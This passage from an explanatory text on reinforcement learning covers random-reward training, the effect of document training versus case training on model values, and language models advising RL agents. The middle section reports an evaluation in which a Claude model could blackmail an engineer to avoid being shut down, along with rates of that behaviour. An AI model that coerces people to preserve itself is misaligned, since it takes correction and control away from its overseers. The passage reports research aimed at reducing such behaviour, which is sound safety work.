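The researchers then asked whether later versions gain more only because they write better answers, which would give random rewards more good answers to reinforce. They took one version from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, had each write a set of answers, and trained both versions on both sets with identical random rewards. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times.

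| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from its weights. Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later version on meaningless strings of tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

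These results rule out memorised test problems as the whole explanation, but the headline figures come from the luckiest runs. In the second row of the table, one of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points to reach 80%, which accounts for over 90% of the average gain. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. To find the lucky run, a designer would have to test all 16 on problems with known answers, and she could use those same problems to reward correct answers instead. Random rewards are more useful for finding out what a starting model could easily learn than for teaching it.

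### Training on documents and training on cases

A designer who puts knowledge into the starting weights must also choose the form of the training text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms by testing a Claude model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper uses two training methods. Document training continues pretraining on generated texts, such as essays about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by some general chat training. Case training is supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant responds well.

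| Training material | Method | Test | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | Case training | Average of three dilemmas | 22% to 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning as well | Case training | Average of three dilemmas | 22% to about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | Case training | Average of three dilemmas | 22% to about 1% |
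| Essays on Claude's principles, and stories | Document training | Blackmail dilemma | 65% to 19% |

The last row used a different test and had a different starting rate, so it doesn't show that documents work less well. For a fairer comparison, the researchers rewrote each set of documents as questions and answers and trained separate models on the two forms. The models trained on documents knew the principles better and made up fewer details about them. On open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour, the two groups of models were much closer.

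Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is accustomed to learning facts from documents, and that what it learns from conversations is mainly how to use those facts. They found that training on both worked best.

The benefit of document training also lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. Unlike a Q-learner in a small grid, a language model encounters many situations that its rewards never covered, and its behaviour in them still depends on what it learned earlier. The starting weights are therefore a good place for knowledge about rare situations, but mistakes about those situations can also survive training.

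### Language models as advisers to other agents

A language model can also supply knowledge to a different agent, such as a robot that begins with random weights. The designer has to choose how the agent will use the model's advice. Eureka (2023) has a language model write the reward as code, trains an agent with that reward, and then has the model revise the code based on the results. The model can instead assign a probability to each action, and the agent uses these probabilities as its starting policy. In Q-shaping, the model estimates the actions' values, and these estimates guide the agent early in training.

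If the advice is a score for each state, Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a simple learner with a table behaves the same whether the designer puts the score in potential-based reward code or in the starting values. Advice about actions can make more of a difference, because it changes what the agent tries before it has received any reward.

Suppose a task requires five correct commands in a row, with 20 to choose from each time, and only the finished task earns a reward. An agent that picks commands at random succeeds once in 3.2 million attempts. If a language model assigns 60% probability to the right command at each step, an agent that follows these probabilities succeeds about once in 13 attempts. If the model is instead used to give a bonus for each correct command, the agent still has to find each command by chance, which takes about 100 attempts in total if it repeats every command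 that earned a bonus.

The action probabilities are only this effective when they are right. If the model is wrong about one command and gives the correct one a probability of 0.1%, success takes about 7,700 attempts on average. A bonus for the wrong command could be worse, since an agent that keeps collecting it might never try the right one.

An agent can soon learn to abandon a bad starting policy, but a penalty for leaving that policy can keep the agent close to it. Suppose the agent now chooses only once between the locked door, worth 0, and the longer route, worth about 0.89. A language model that has no information about the lock gives the door a probability of 95%. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy under the penalty takes the longer route 99.7% of the time. With a strength of 1, it still chooses the door 89% of the time, even if the agent has learned that the door is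 locked. A designer who isn't sure of the language model's probabilities can reduce the penalty as the agent gains experience, much as she can let a reward bonus expire.
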